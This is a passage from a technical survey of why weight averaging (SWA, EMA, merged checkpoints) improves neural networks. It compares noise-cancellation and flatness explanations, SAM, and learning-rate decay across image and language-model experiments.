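Let $f(x,w)$ be the output for input $x$, and let $\bar w$ be the mean of $M$ sets of weights $w_1,\dots,w_M$. If they are close together, a first-order expansion gives

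$$f(x,w_m)\approx f(x,\bar w)+\nabla f(x,\bar w)^\top(w_m-\bar w).$$

When we average over the $M$ networks, the displacements $w_m-\bar w$ sum to zero, so the gradient term vanishes and the mean prediction is approximately $f(x,\bar w)$. The remaining error is proportional to the square of the largest displacement. For example, if a network has one weight $w$ and outputs $w^2$, weights of 0.9 and 1.1 give outputs of 0.81 and 1.21, which differ by 0.40. The mean of these outputs is 1.01, which differs by only 0.01 from the output of 1 given by the averaged weight.

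This doesn't quite prove that averaging weights gives the benefit of an ensemble, because that benefit is just as small. If the right answer in the example is 2, averaging the predictions lowers the mean squared error by 0.04, but averaging the weights lowers it by only 0.02. If the right answer is 0, averaging the weights lowers it by 0.06, which is more than the ensemble does. Moving the weights closer together shrinks all these gains in about the same proportion. How much of the ensemble's benefit weight averaging provides depends on how curved the output is, and has to be measured.

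Izmailov and colleagues found close agreement between averaging weights and averaging predictions on CIFAR-100. Ramé and colleagues later trained networks on clip art, product pictures and photographs from the OfficeHome dataset, combined between two and nine of them, and tested the result on the dataset's fourth domain, art. Averaging the weights worked slightly but consistently better than averaging the predictions.

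### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

The error of an ensemble has a standard decomposition, which Ramé and colleagues extend to averaged weights. For squared error, the expected error on the test domain is

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\right]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The expectation is over test examples.

- **Bias** is the difference between the right answer and the mean prediction over all the training runs that could have taken place. Every run shares it, so averaging cannot reduce it.
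- **Variance** is the prediction variance of a single network, or how much its output on a given input changes between runs.
- **Covariance** measures how far two of the averaged networks err in the same direction.
- **Locality** is the error from averaging weights instead of predictions. $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected square of the largest distance between a network and the average.

The factors $1/M$ and $(M-1)/M$ come from the variance of a mean. Squaring a sum of $M$ deviations gives $M$ squares and $M(M-1)$ products of different deviations, and dividing these counts by $M^2$ gives the two factors.

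With ten networks and a covariance of zero, the middle two terms add up to a tenth of the variance. If the covariance is 0.9 of the variance, they add up to $0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.91$ of the variance. Averaging then removes only 9% of the variance, and averaging infinitely many networks would remove only 10%. Iterates from a single run share their starting point, settings and order of batches, so their errors should be closely related. Ramé and colleagues therefore average the final weights of separate runs, which they call diverse weight averaging (DiWA). The runs start from the same pretrained network and use slightly different settings, which keeps the locality term small. With very different settings, or differently initialised final layers, the average could be worse than the individual networks.

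### Prediction variance is not iterate variance

The statistical explanation of SWA concerns how the weights move within one run, whereas the variance in this decomposition is measured across runs. Suppose a prediction's error has one random part that stays the same throughout a run, with variance $A$, and another that changes from step to step, with variance $B$. Averaging $M$ well-separated iterates from one run leaves a variance of $A+B/M$, while averaging one network from each of $M$ runs leaves $(A+B)/M$. Classical iterate averaging can reduce only the $B$ term, so evidence that reducing $A$ helps does not support the statistical explanation of SWA.

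The balance between $A$ and $B$ may also change on unfamiliar data. When the loss is squared error and the network fits the training set closely, the curvature along a direction equals the mean squared sensitivity of the training predictions to that direction. Moving the weights along a flat direction therefore hardly changes predictions on the training images, but it may strongly change predictions on sketches.

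In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, suppose predictions on a new domain are equally sensitive to both directions. Averaging 1,000 consecutive iterates removes 63% of the prediction variance on the training inputs but only 27% on the new domain, because the weights move too slowly in the flat direction for their errors to cancel. Averaging the last iterates of ten independent, settled runs removes 90% on both, so in this model its advantage over averaging consecutive iterates is larger on the new domain.

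### How much separate runs add in practice

On DomainBed, the advantage of separate runs is small. Ramé and colleagues report the following mean accuracies over the same five datasets. The two columns differ in whether the final layer started from random values or from values fitted before the rest of the network was trained.

| Method | Random final layer | Fitted final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.6 | 65.6 |
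| Average along one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Average of weights from 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Average of weights from 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Average of predictions from 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |

With a random final layer, averaging along one run raises accuracy by 2.0 points and averaging across 20 runs raises it by 2.2. If the covariance within a run were 0.9 of the variance, averaging along one run would remove at most 10% of the variance, while averaging 20 unrelated runs would remove 95%. Accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to the fall in variance, but such different reductions are hard to reconcile with nearly equal gains. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, the one-run average was a point ahead. Ramé and colleagues attribute the weaker results there to a few bad runs.

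A likely reason is that iterates from one run are less alike on unseen domains than the theory suggests. Cha and colleagues found that accuracy fluctuated a lot during plain training on PACS. Averaging within a single run could smooth out these fluctuations, as the statistical explanation requires. The theory of Ramé and colleagues better explains the extra gain from separate runs, which was larger on the art domain of OfficeHome. Accuracy there was 62.9% with plain training, 65.0% with averaging along one run and 67.3% with averaging across 20 runs.

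### Similar curvature, different accuracy

In their most direct test of flatness, Ramé and colleagues used the trace of the Hessian to compare solutions from plain training, SAM and averaging along one run, on both the training domains and the art domain. SAM's solutions were about as flat as the averaged ones but less accurate on art. Averaging the iterates of a SAM run gave the flattest solutions, but they were less accurate than averages of iterates from plain training.

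SAM had the same effect on averages across runs. It raised the accuracy of a single network on art from 62.9% to 63.5%, well within the spread between repetitions, but lowered that of a 20-run average from 67.3% to 66.7%. Networks taken from different points of a SAM run also made more of the same mistakes than networks from an ordinary run. Cha and colleagues had suspected this loss of diversity, and the decomposition shows how it could matter. For example, if SAM reduced the variance of each network from 1 to 0.9 but raised the covariance from 0.5 to 0.6, a single network would improve, while the variance of a 20-network average would rise from about 0.53 to 0.62.

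These results are strong evidence against the claim that averaging works on unfamiliar images because of a low Hessian trace. They are weaker evidence against flatness in a broader sense, because the trace describes the loss only very close to a solution. Cha and colleagues measured the loss at a distance from the solution and found that averaging gave flatter solutions than SAM. The two measures should agree very close to a solution. The conflicting results could come from the distance, the dataset or the kind of averaging. Differences in weight size are a less likely cause than in the 2018 experiments, because Ramé and colleagues froze the batch normalisation layers, so doubling the weights before such a layer would have changed the network's output.

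### When averaging cannot help

The decomposition also implies that averaging should fail under correlation shift, where the relation between images and labels changes in the new domain. This change increases the bias, which averaging does not reduce. Ramé and colleagues distinguish this from diversity shift, where the images look different but the right label for a given image is the same. They show that for very wide networks, under simplifying assumptions, prediction variance grows as the new images become less similar to the training images.

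ColoredMNIST is a set of coloured handwritten digits with a correlation shift, meaning that the relation between colour and label differs between domains and is reversed in one of them. Mean accuracy over three test domains was 51.7% for plain training, 50.3% for averaging weights along one run and 50.8% for averaging weights from 20 runs. On the domain with the reversed relation, every method got about 10%. A network that relied on colour alone would score about the same, and averaging the weights of several such networks gives another network that relies on colour.

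This failure fits the variance account, although that account predicts no benefit rather than a loss. Averaging the predictions of 20 runs reduced performance by only 0.4 points, so some of the loss probably comes from averaging weights that were too far apart. The experiment is not evidence against the bound of Cha and colleagues, because they assume that the same labelling rule holds in every domain.

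### What the loss looks like around SWA and SAM

SAM and weight averaging find different solutions. Kaddour and colleagues compared them on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and on a graph network that summarises Python code from the Code2 dataset. They started training from the same initial weights and plotted the loss along straight lines between the solutions. SWA's solution was in the same basin as the ordinary training solution, but well away from the steep rise in loss near it. SAM's solution was in a different basin, separated from the first by a high loss barrier.

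The SAM solution was also close to a steep side of its own basin. Moving a tenth of the way towards the ordinary solution gave about twice the loss of moving equally far in the opposite direction. For SWA the two losses were about equal. Part of this difference comes from the choice of line, since there is a loss barrier between the SAM and ordinary solutions but not between the SWA and ordinary solutions. But when Kaddour and colleagues averaged the SAM iterates for the Wide ResNet, SAM was also near the steep side along the line to that average, and the average was in a flatter region.

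The original geometric explanation depends on where a network sits within a region of low loss, which the curvature at a single point does not measure. SAM can find a wide basin and still stop near its edge. Comparing SAM with averaging at equal curvature therefore doesn't show whether a central position helps. The extra gain from averaging SAM's iterates doesn't show this either, because averaging also removes their noise.

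Kaddour and colleagues also measured curvature by computing the largest Hessian eigenvalue for each batch of training data and taking the median. The gains are in percentage points of accuracy for CIFAR-100 and of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) for Code2.

| | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, largest eigenvalue | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
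| CIFAR-100, gain | – | 1.62 | 1.82 | 2.24 |
| Code2, largest eigenvalue | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |
| Code2, gain | – | 0.83 | 0.57 | 1.10 |

On CIFAR-100, the flatter solutions are always more accurate, as expected under the geometric explanation. On Code2, SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue by about a third while averaging barely changes it, yet averaging improves the score more. So averaging can help without reducing this kind of sharpness. Two tasks are too few to show which pattern is more common.

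### Forty-two tasks

Kaddour and colleagues compared the methods on 42 tasks. Their version of SWA averaged the iterates of the ordinary training run, without the original's switch to a high constant or cyclical learning rate, so the comparison is closer to a test of tail averaging.

The results varied greatly with the kind of task. SAM raised the mean score on nine of ten language tasks, while averaging gained more than 0.1 points on only one. On twelve graph tasks, averaging helped on ten and SAM on five, though one of SAM's gains was smaller than the standard error. Changing the network could also reverse the ranking. In predicting missing citations between papers, SAM gained 1.32 points with one graph network and averaging lost 0.05, while with another network averaging gained 1.15 and SAM lost 0.31. If both methods worked only by finding flatter weights, and flatness always helped, it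 would be odd for the tasks where SAM helped to differ so much from those where averaging did.

Kaddour and colleagues report that averaging SAM's iterates did better than the worse of SAM and weight averaging alone in 39 of the 42 tasks, but this is a weak test. By mean score, the combination beat both methods in 20 tasks. It was most useful where each method already worked alone. The combination beat both in 10 of the 14 tasks where each method gained more than 0.1 points, and in 10 of the other 28.

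Combining weight averaging with methods that seek flatness directly often helps on data like the training data, including CIFAR-100, but it hurt on the unfamiliar domains of DomainBed. Ramé and colleagues argue that variance matters more on unfamiliar data, where better individual networks do not make up for the lost diversity. This is plausible, but the two groups also used different networks, training lengths and kinds of averaging, which could also explain the different results.

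### SAM changes more than flatness

Any comparison with SAM assumes that SAM's other effects on the network are unimportant, which is doubtful. Ramé and colleagues cite an observation that, when used to train CLIP, a model of images and captions, SAM drastically reduced the rank of the model's internal representations, meaning that they varied along fewer independent directions. This could reduce diversity however flat the solution is. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) concerns another effect of SAM, on how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

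It is unclear whether SAM's benefits come from flatness. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma, who argue that minimising sharpness is not the only reason algorithms like SAM generalise better. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) cites explanations based on normalisation layers and on the forgetting of a model's biases. So when SAM performs worse than averaging, the cause may be a side effect of SAM rather than flatness being unimportant.

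Evidence from sharp solutions avoids this problem. Using adaptive methods, Granziol and colleagues found accurate solutions that appeared sharper than SGD's. If they really were sharper, low curvature is not necessary for good test accuracy, and the results of Ramé and colleagues suggest that it is not sufficient either. But some of the difference in sharpness between the adaptive and SGD solutions may come from the size of the weights, which adaptive methods can also change.

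## Averaging and learning rate decay as substitutes

Learning rate decay also removes noise from the final weights. If averaging helps mainly by cancelling noise, the two methods should be nearly interchangeable. Under the geometric explanation, an average should do better than a decayed run if the bottom of the low-loss region is flat.

### Averages rewritten as learning rate schedules

The link between averaging and decay is mostly arithmetic, as Sandler and colleagues show. Suppose that SGD takes four steps from $w_0$ at a constant learning rate $\alpha$, with batch gradients $g_1$ to $g_4$. The first gradient contributes to all four iterates, the second to three of them, the third to two and the fourth to one. The mean of the four iterates is therefore

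$$\bar w = w_0-\alpha\left(g_1+\tfrac34 g_2+\tfrac12 g_3+\tfrac14 g_4\right).$$

If we average the iterates after each of four SGD steps at a constant learning rate $\alpha$, we get the same point that a run from the same start would reach with learning rates of $\alpha$, $\tfrac34\alpha$, $\tfrac12\alpha$ and $\tfrac14\alpha$, as long as its gradients were the same. An equal average of constant-rate iterates therefore imitates a linear decay.

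Other averages correspond to other learning rate schedules. In each case, the factor multiplying a gradient is the sum of the averaging coefficients of the iterates that come after it. In the table, $m$ is the number of steps left, including the current one.

| Average | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|
| Last $k$ iterates, equally weighted | $\alpha m/k$ over the last $k$ steps |
| Two iterates $k$ steps apart | $\alpha/2$ over the last $k$ steps |
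| EMA | $\alpha(1-\beta^m)$ |

For an EMA with $\beta = 0.999$, the equivalent learning rate is still 99% of $\alpha$ with 4,600 steps left. It falls to half of $\alpha$ with 693 steps left, then drops steeply to almost zero.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, derive a weighted average of iterates from a learning rate schedule. Each iterate's coefficient is the drop in the learning rate immediately after it, as a fraction of $\alpha$. For example, if the learning rate is 1, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.13 times $\alpha$ over four steps and then falls to zero, the coefficients are 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, from the oldest iterate to the newest. This schedule falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the oldest iterate has the largest coefficient, whereas an EMA gives more weight to newer iterates.

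### Matching losses, different weights

The derivation assumes that the averaged run and the decayed run have the same gradients. The two runs can use the same batches, but they compute the gradients at different weights.

Sandler and colleagues tested how well learning rate schedules match weight averaging, using a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. At many points in a long run, they branched off short runs that used the schedule equivalent to each average. The branches lasted up to 1,000 steps for the equal and two-point averages and 3,000 steps for the EMA. Each branch's final accuracy closely matched that of the corresponding average on both training and validation images.

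In one comparison, two runs started from step 75,000, the first with a learning rate of 0.05 and the second with 0.025. The loss at the midpoint of the first run's path tracked the loss of the second run, but the two sets of weights moved apart. They were still much closer than the weights of two runs with different batches.

Sandler and colleagues say that the gradient on a fixed batch changed very little. Its length changed by less than 5% over 1,000 steps, but the cosine between its old and new directions was only "generally above 0.5", which allows angles of up to 60 degrees. The derivation's assumption is therefore only roughly true, and the close match in loss needs another explanation.

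The table uses the noisy quadratic from earlier to compare an average over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 with a linear decay from 0.1 to zero over the same steps. All runs start with the noise level that SGD has at a constant rate of 0.1.

| | Steep, $\lambda=1$ | Flat, $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, last iterate at constant rate | 0.053 | 5.0 |
| Variance, average | 0.00099 | 3.7 |
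| Variance, last iterate after decay | 0.0044 | 3.7 |
| Starting distance left, constant rate | 0% | 37% |
| Starting distance left, average | 1% | 63% |
| Starting distance left, decay | 0% | 61% |

In the flat direction, the gradient hardly changes in 1,000 steps, so averaging and decay give nearly the same result. Decay also loses about as much progress as averaging does. In the steep direction, the gradient does change, and the variances differ by a factor of more than four. But both methods remove over 90% of the noise there, so the difference adds only 0.0017 to the loss.

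For a single direction, a suitable decay can match the average almost exactly. Hu and colleagues solve the case where the learning rate at step $t$ is $\alpha/(2+\alpha\lambda t)$. After $n$ steps the last iterate is

$$w_n=\frac{(2-\alpha\lambda)\,w_0-\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\xi_t}{2+\alpha\lambda(n-1)}.$$

Every noise term has the same coefficient, as is nearly true of a long equal average. With $\alpha\lambda = 0.1$ and $n = 1000$, the variance is 0.00096, compared with 0.00099 for the average. But the schedule depends on $\lambda$. If it is tuned to the steep direction in the table, the last iterate still has 96% of its starting distance left in the flat direction, whereas the constant-rate average has 63%.

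### Fast and slow directions

Sandler and colleagues distinguish fast directions, where SGD soon settles into random fluctuation, from slow ones, where it is still drifting towards the minimum. They simulated one of each, with curvatures of 1 and 0.015. In the slow direction, SGD needs about 920 steps to halve its distance from the minimum at a learning rate of 0.05, and about 2,300 at 0.02. The lower rate reduced the noise but slowed progress. An EMA at the higher rate reduced the noise without slowing SGD, and nearly all of the EMA's effect was in the fast direction.

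For the mean of two iterates $k$ steps apart, they derive how far averaging reduces the fluctuations. Once SGD has settled, the variance along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is about what it would be for a single iterate at a learning rate of

$$\alpha\,\frac{1+(1-\alpha\lambda)^k}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $k = 1000$, this is $0.5\alpha$ in their fast direction and $0.74\alpha$ in the slow one. In a direction so slow that SGD hardly moves in 1,000 steps, it is almost $\alpha$.

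Researchers who train language models now often describe the same idea as a "river valley". Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proposed this picture in 2024 to explain the warmup-stable-decay schedule, and *Through the River* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare decay with averaging. In this picture, the loss surface is a winding ravine with steep walls, and a river runs along its gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, SGD bounces between the walls but travels quickly downstream. Decay then brings it down to the river, which explains why pretraining loss often seems almost stuck at a constant learning rate and then drops sharply once the rate decays. Averaging instead cancels out the bouncing between the walls.

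Song and colleagues illustrate the picture with a loss of two weights,

$$\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2+\log\!\left(1+e^{-w_1}\right).$$

The river is the curve $w_1w_2=1$, and the loss along it falls slowly as $w_1$ grows. Between $w_1=1$ and $w_1=3$, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05, while the largest curvature rises from about 2 to about 9. So, at least in this example, the weights with lower loss are sharper.

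The river also bends, which limits how far back an average should reach. The mean of the two points just described is $(2,\tfrac23)$, where the loss is 0.18, compared with 0.13 on the river at $w_1=2$. An average over a long stretch of the run can therefore sit partway up the bank as well as lag behind SGD.

The river valley picture is geometric, but it is closer to the statistical explanation than to the one in the 2018 paper. The bouncing is noise in steep directions, and removing it lowers the training loss. The picture doesn't require a train-test shift or imply that a wide valley is better than a narrow one. It also implies that learning rate decay and averaging are two ways to remove this noise.

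### Faster training, little gain at the end

Ajroldi and colleagues ran the broadest test, using AlgoPerf, a benchmark that sets a demanding target score for each task. They added either a rolling-window average or an EMA to heavily tuned runs with NadamW, a close relative of AdamW. Across seven tasks, the averaged weights reached the target in 78% of the steps that the ordinary weights needed. They estimate that training time for the whole benchmark falls from 636 GPU-hours to 548 with the rolling window and 540 with the EMA.

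Most of this advantage disappeared by the end of training. The baseline used cosine decay, so in the middle of a run its learning rate was still high and its weights were noisy. The averaged weights at that point performed about as well as a separate, shorter run whose learning rate had already decayed.

Ajroldi and colleagues also trained a speech recognition network with three learning rate schedules: no decay, decay to half the peak rate, and decay to zero. Averaging helped a great deal when the rate decayed little or not at all. With decay to zero, the averaged and ordinary weights ended up almost equal. We would expect this if averaging and decay remove the same noise.

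But averaging did not fully replace decay. Even after extensive tuning of the averages, a constant learning rate with averaging did worse than a decaying rate on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied a lot between runs. On two tasks the constant-rate average reached the target, but later than the runs with decay.

The schedule equivalence suggests one reason. Averaging over a short window imitates a short decay, whereas cosine decay lowers the rate over most of the run. A longer window imitates a longer decay less accurately, because all its gradients are computed at noisy weights. The noise makes no difference on average if the loss is quadratic, but it can if the river curves. The result also fits poorly with the geometric explanation, which predicts the opposite on a level floor.

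### Why pretraining on fresh text is a cleaner test

Much of language model pretraining uses each piece of text only once, so there is almost no train-test shift. If averaging lowers the held-out loss there, it cannot be because the average tolerates such a shift better. The width of the optimum could still matter for other purposes, such as later fine-tuning or benchmarks that differ from the training text.

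Meterez and colleagues ran this kind of test with models of 150 and 300 million parameters on web text, without repeating data. They measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The smaller model trained for up to 32 times that length and the larger one for up to 16 times. They tuned a separate run with cosine decay for each length, and compared these runs with a single run at a constant learning rate whose weights were averaged with an EMA. The EMA's half-life was always about 4% of the steps so far.

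With the settings of the constant-rate run chosen at four times the Chinchilla length and then kept fixed, the smaller model's loss was at most 0.0051 above that of the tuned cosine runs at every later length. The larger model's loss was below that of the cosine runs from four to 16 times the Chinchilla length. A schedule in which the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the step count, also with an EMA, did about as well, as did ordinary decays over the last tenth of training.

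Averaging came much closer to fully replacing learning rate decay in Meterez and colleagues' runs than in Ajroldi and colleagues' experiments, perhaps partly because the averaging window lengthened during training. Meterez and colleagues cite earlier language model experiments in which averaging over a fixed window helped throughout training but did not quite match decay. Their own runs used fairly small models and no weight decay, so the result may not carry over to every pretraining run.

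They then tested the noise explanation more directly by increasing the batch size for the smaller model from 256 to 4,096 sequences, which cuts the variance of the gradient noise to a sixteenth. Decay then has less noise to remove but still slows progress, so its benefit should be smaller relative to the progress lost. At every length beyond the shortest, the constant rate with averaging generally beat cosine decay. The square-root schedule also beat cosine but did worse than the constant rate. The quadratic model predicts both results, but it has no bearing here on whether the average is in a wider region.

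Averaging at a constant learning rate also improved a much larger model. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of about 3 billion parameters that recovers words from noisy versions of them instead of predicting the next word. They trained it on 4 trillion tokens without decaying the learning rate, then computed an EMA from checkpoints saved every 20 billion tokens. The EMA lowered the held-out loss from 1.006 to 0.968 and raised average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 41.8% to 43.4%. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the averaged model still scored higher, at 44.5% versus 43.3%.

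The half-life of this EMA was 1% of the run, which spanned about two saved states near the end. If the noise in different states is independent, the EMA reduces variance as much as an equal average of about six states. A large gain from so few states fits the statistical explanation well. But no run used a decayed learning rate, so the result does not show whether decay would have done as well.

### Training without a decay phase

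Tian and colleagues did make that comparison, with a model of 16.3 billion parameters that uses 1.4 billion of them for each token. They started from a network already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then continued training it in two separate runs, each on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They lowered the learning rate in one run, and in the other they kept it constant and averaged states saved every 25 billion tokens, which they call merging.

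The figures are mean scores over a large set of benchmarks.

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Learning rate decay | 62.67 |
| Merging, EMA | 63.01 |
| Merging, equal weights | 63.95 |
| Merging, weights that imitate a fast-then-slow decay | 64.06 |

Merging is ahead by up to 1.4 points, which is more than simple substitution predicts. However, Tian and colleagues report the state with the best benchmark average for each method, and they tried several merging windows, so merging had more chances to score well by luck. They also compared the methods earlier in pretraining, on ordinary text. At five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, merging four states gave nearly the same results as a full decay over 100 billion tokens.

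Combining averaging with learning rate decay did not help. Merging states from within a decay phase gave no improvement over the decay alone. A decay started from a merged model was ahead at first but finished no better than one started from an ordinary state. This strongly supports treating decay and averaging as substitutes, since two methods with different benefits should do better together.

In another of their comparisons, the gain grew with the number of states merged, up to eight. Within a window of 80 billion tokens, a single state scored 60.33, and merges of two, four, eight and 16 states scored 62.77, 63.36, 63.78 and 63.63. If the noise in the states is independent, merging two removes half of it, merging four removes three quarters and merging eight removes seven eighths. The scores rise in roughly this way, although a benchmark score need not fall in proportion to the noise.

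In schedule-free training, which Aaron Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, the average also affects where SGD computes its gradients. The method keeps a fast-moving point $z$ and its running average $x$:

$$y_t=(1-\beta)z_t+\beta x_t,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\alpha g(y_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\left(1-\tfrac1{t+1}\right)x_t+\tfrac1{t+1}z_{t+1}.$$

The method computes the gradient $g$ at $y$, a point between the current iterate and the average $x$, and returns $x$. With $\beta=0$, this is ordinary Polyak–Ruppert averaging. With $\beta$ close to one, it computes gradients near the average, where the noise is lower.

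Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model on 6 billion tokens, once with AdamW at a constant learning rate and once with a schedule-free version of AdamW. Either learning rate decay or an EMA of the weights improved the AdamW run, but neither improved the well-tuned schedule-free run. A short decay with AdamW lowered the loss sharply when it started from the AdamW run's checkpoints, but hardly changed it when it started from the schedule-free run's checkpoints.

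They also show that a further average is useless here because $x$ is already a weighted average of the points $y$. With $\beta=0.95$, the best setting they found, about half of the weight is on the last 3.4% of the run. With $\beta$ at 0.1 or 0.5, the average extends much further back, and a final decay did help. In a modified version that sets the length of the average separately, about half of the weight is on the last 0.35% of the run, and the loss was lower still. The evidence is from small models, but it fits the noise account well, since decay stops helping once the average is suitable.

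### Varying the final learning rate and the average separately

The experiments so far mostly compare complete recipes. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, varied the final learning rate and the averaging separately. They trained a 286-million-parameter language model for 3,000 steps and let its learning rate fall to 5%, 10% or 15% of the peak, then held it there. From each run they took the last iterate $w_T$ and the equal average $\bar w$ of eight iterates from the last 7.5% of training. They returned a mixture of the two:

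$$(1-\phi)\,w_T+\phi\,\bar w.$$

In a quadratic basin, a little averaging helps if removing noise lowers the expected loss more than moving back towards older weights raises it. The expected loss is a parabola in the mixing coefficient $\phi$, so the best mixture can lie between the last iterate and the full average.

The schedule equivalence explains why averaging should favour a higher final learning rate. Suppose training ends with a single step from $w_0$ to $w_1=w_0-\alpha g$, and $\bar w$ is the mean of these two points. The mixture $(1-\phi)w_1+\phi\bar w$ equals $w_0-\alpha(1-\phi/2)\,g$, which is the same as taking a smaller step. The best $\alpha$ is therefore larger by a factor of $1/(1-\phi/2)$, which is 2 with full averaging ($\phi=1$). The equivalence is exact here because there is only one gradient.

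The experimental results agreed with this. The table gives the change in held-out loss compared with the 5% run, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, with 95% intervals over five data orders. The mixture uses $\phi=0.55$ throughout.

| Final learning rate | Last iterate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of peak | +0.92 ± 0.84 | −0.49 ± 0.79 |
| 15% of peak | +3.76 ± 0.77 | −0.84 ± 0.74 |

Raising the final learning rate to 15% made the last iterate worse but the mixture better. At final rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, the best amount of averaging was $\phi=0.40$, 0.55 and 0.70, and the gain over the last iterate was 0.8, 2.1 and 5.5 thousandths. Ousherovitch and Wang found the same pattern, with smaller gains, when they trained all the weights with AdamW instead of their usual combination of optimisers.

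At the 5% rate, the full average was 0.7 thousandths worse than the last iterate. Lag is the likely cause. The run used fewer than 100 million tokens, about a third of a token per parameter, so the network was still learning quickly when training stopped. Averages over a longer stretch did even worse.

Averaging helped some parts of the network more than others. In the runs with a final rate of 10%, averaging only the hidden layers' weight matrices, about 30% of all parameters, gave nearly all of the gain. In a later search, the best rule did not average the input embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers. The model may therefore have fast and slow parts, although the optimiser also used different learning rates for them.

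Combining averaging with learning rate decay gives a small benefit, so the two are not perfect substitutes. In the 286-million-parameter model, the mixture at 15% beat the last iterate at 5% by about 0.0016 bits per byte. In a larger model with a longer run, averaging with a 15% final rate beat the standard decay by 0.00065 bits per byte (0.7196 versus 0.7202), a gain of less than 0.1%, and it did better with all three random seeds.

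### Where averaged weights do better than decayed ones

Averaging can still help when the learning rate decays to zero. *EMA Without the Lag* (2025) found this for EMAs in post-training, where language models learn from smaller and more specialised datasets. A version that corrects for the EMA's lag helped more, and using it with a constant learning rate gave the best results. These findings don't contradict the statistical explanation, because averaging after decay can help if noise remains in flat directions.

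The model from Tian and colleagues is harder to explain. The merged network had a higher language modelling loss than the decayed one, 0.697 against 0.675, but better benchmark scores. It also scored higher after both networks had the same fine-tuning, 64.07 against 62.90. Tian and colleagues suggest that the decayed network had overfitted its training text.

If so, noise removal alone would not explain this benefit. But the benchmarks differ from the text they used to measure the loss, so benchmark scores and loss need not agree. The merged run also kept a high learning rate while training on the higher-quality text, so it may have learned more from that text. Repeating both runs with other random seeds and measuring the loss on text closer to the benchmarks would help decide between these possibilities.

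Averaging showed its clearest advantage in the image classifiers of Morales-Brotons and colleagues, where an EMA beat fully decayed runs, by far the most when many training labels were wrong. A stricter control for the experiment with wrong labels, based on the schedule equivalence, would start at the epoch where the EMA did best and decay the learning rate for only as many steps as the EMA covers. If this short decay did as well as the EMA, the advantage would come from stopping before SGD memorised the labels. If the EMA still did better, noise removal would be a much less convincing explanation.

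A decayed network and a constant-rate average might also differ in curvature. Without noise, gradient descent at learning rate $\alpha$ often increases the largest curvature of the loss to about $2/\alpha$, a limit known as the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold, so the network can become sharper after decay.

Averaging does not seem to lower this curvature by itself. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) trained small networks with exact gradients on 512 images of clothing and averaged the last 512 iterates. At the averaged weights, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was still close to $2/\alpha$, the limit set by the learning rate $\alpha$. Batch sharpness, which reflects the curvature along the gradient, was below that limit, probably because averaging cancelled the oscillation in the steepest direction. Exact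 gradients have no batch noise, so larger networks trained with SGD could behave differently.

This kind of flatness may matter more for what happens after pretraining than for the held-out loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that higher learning rates and shorter decay phases in pretraining let a model learn a new task while forgetting less of what it knew. Training with SAM had a similar effect. Models trained in these ways were also more robust to quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, and to random noise in the weights. An average from a constant-rate run could have the same advantage over a decayed network even if their held-out losses were equal. The advantage would come from the high learning rate, and averaging would let the run keep that rate to the end without returning noisy weights.
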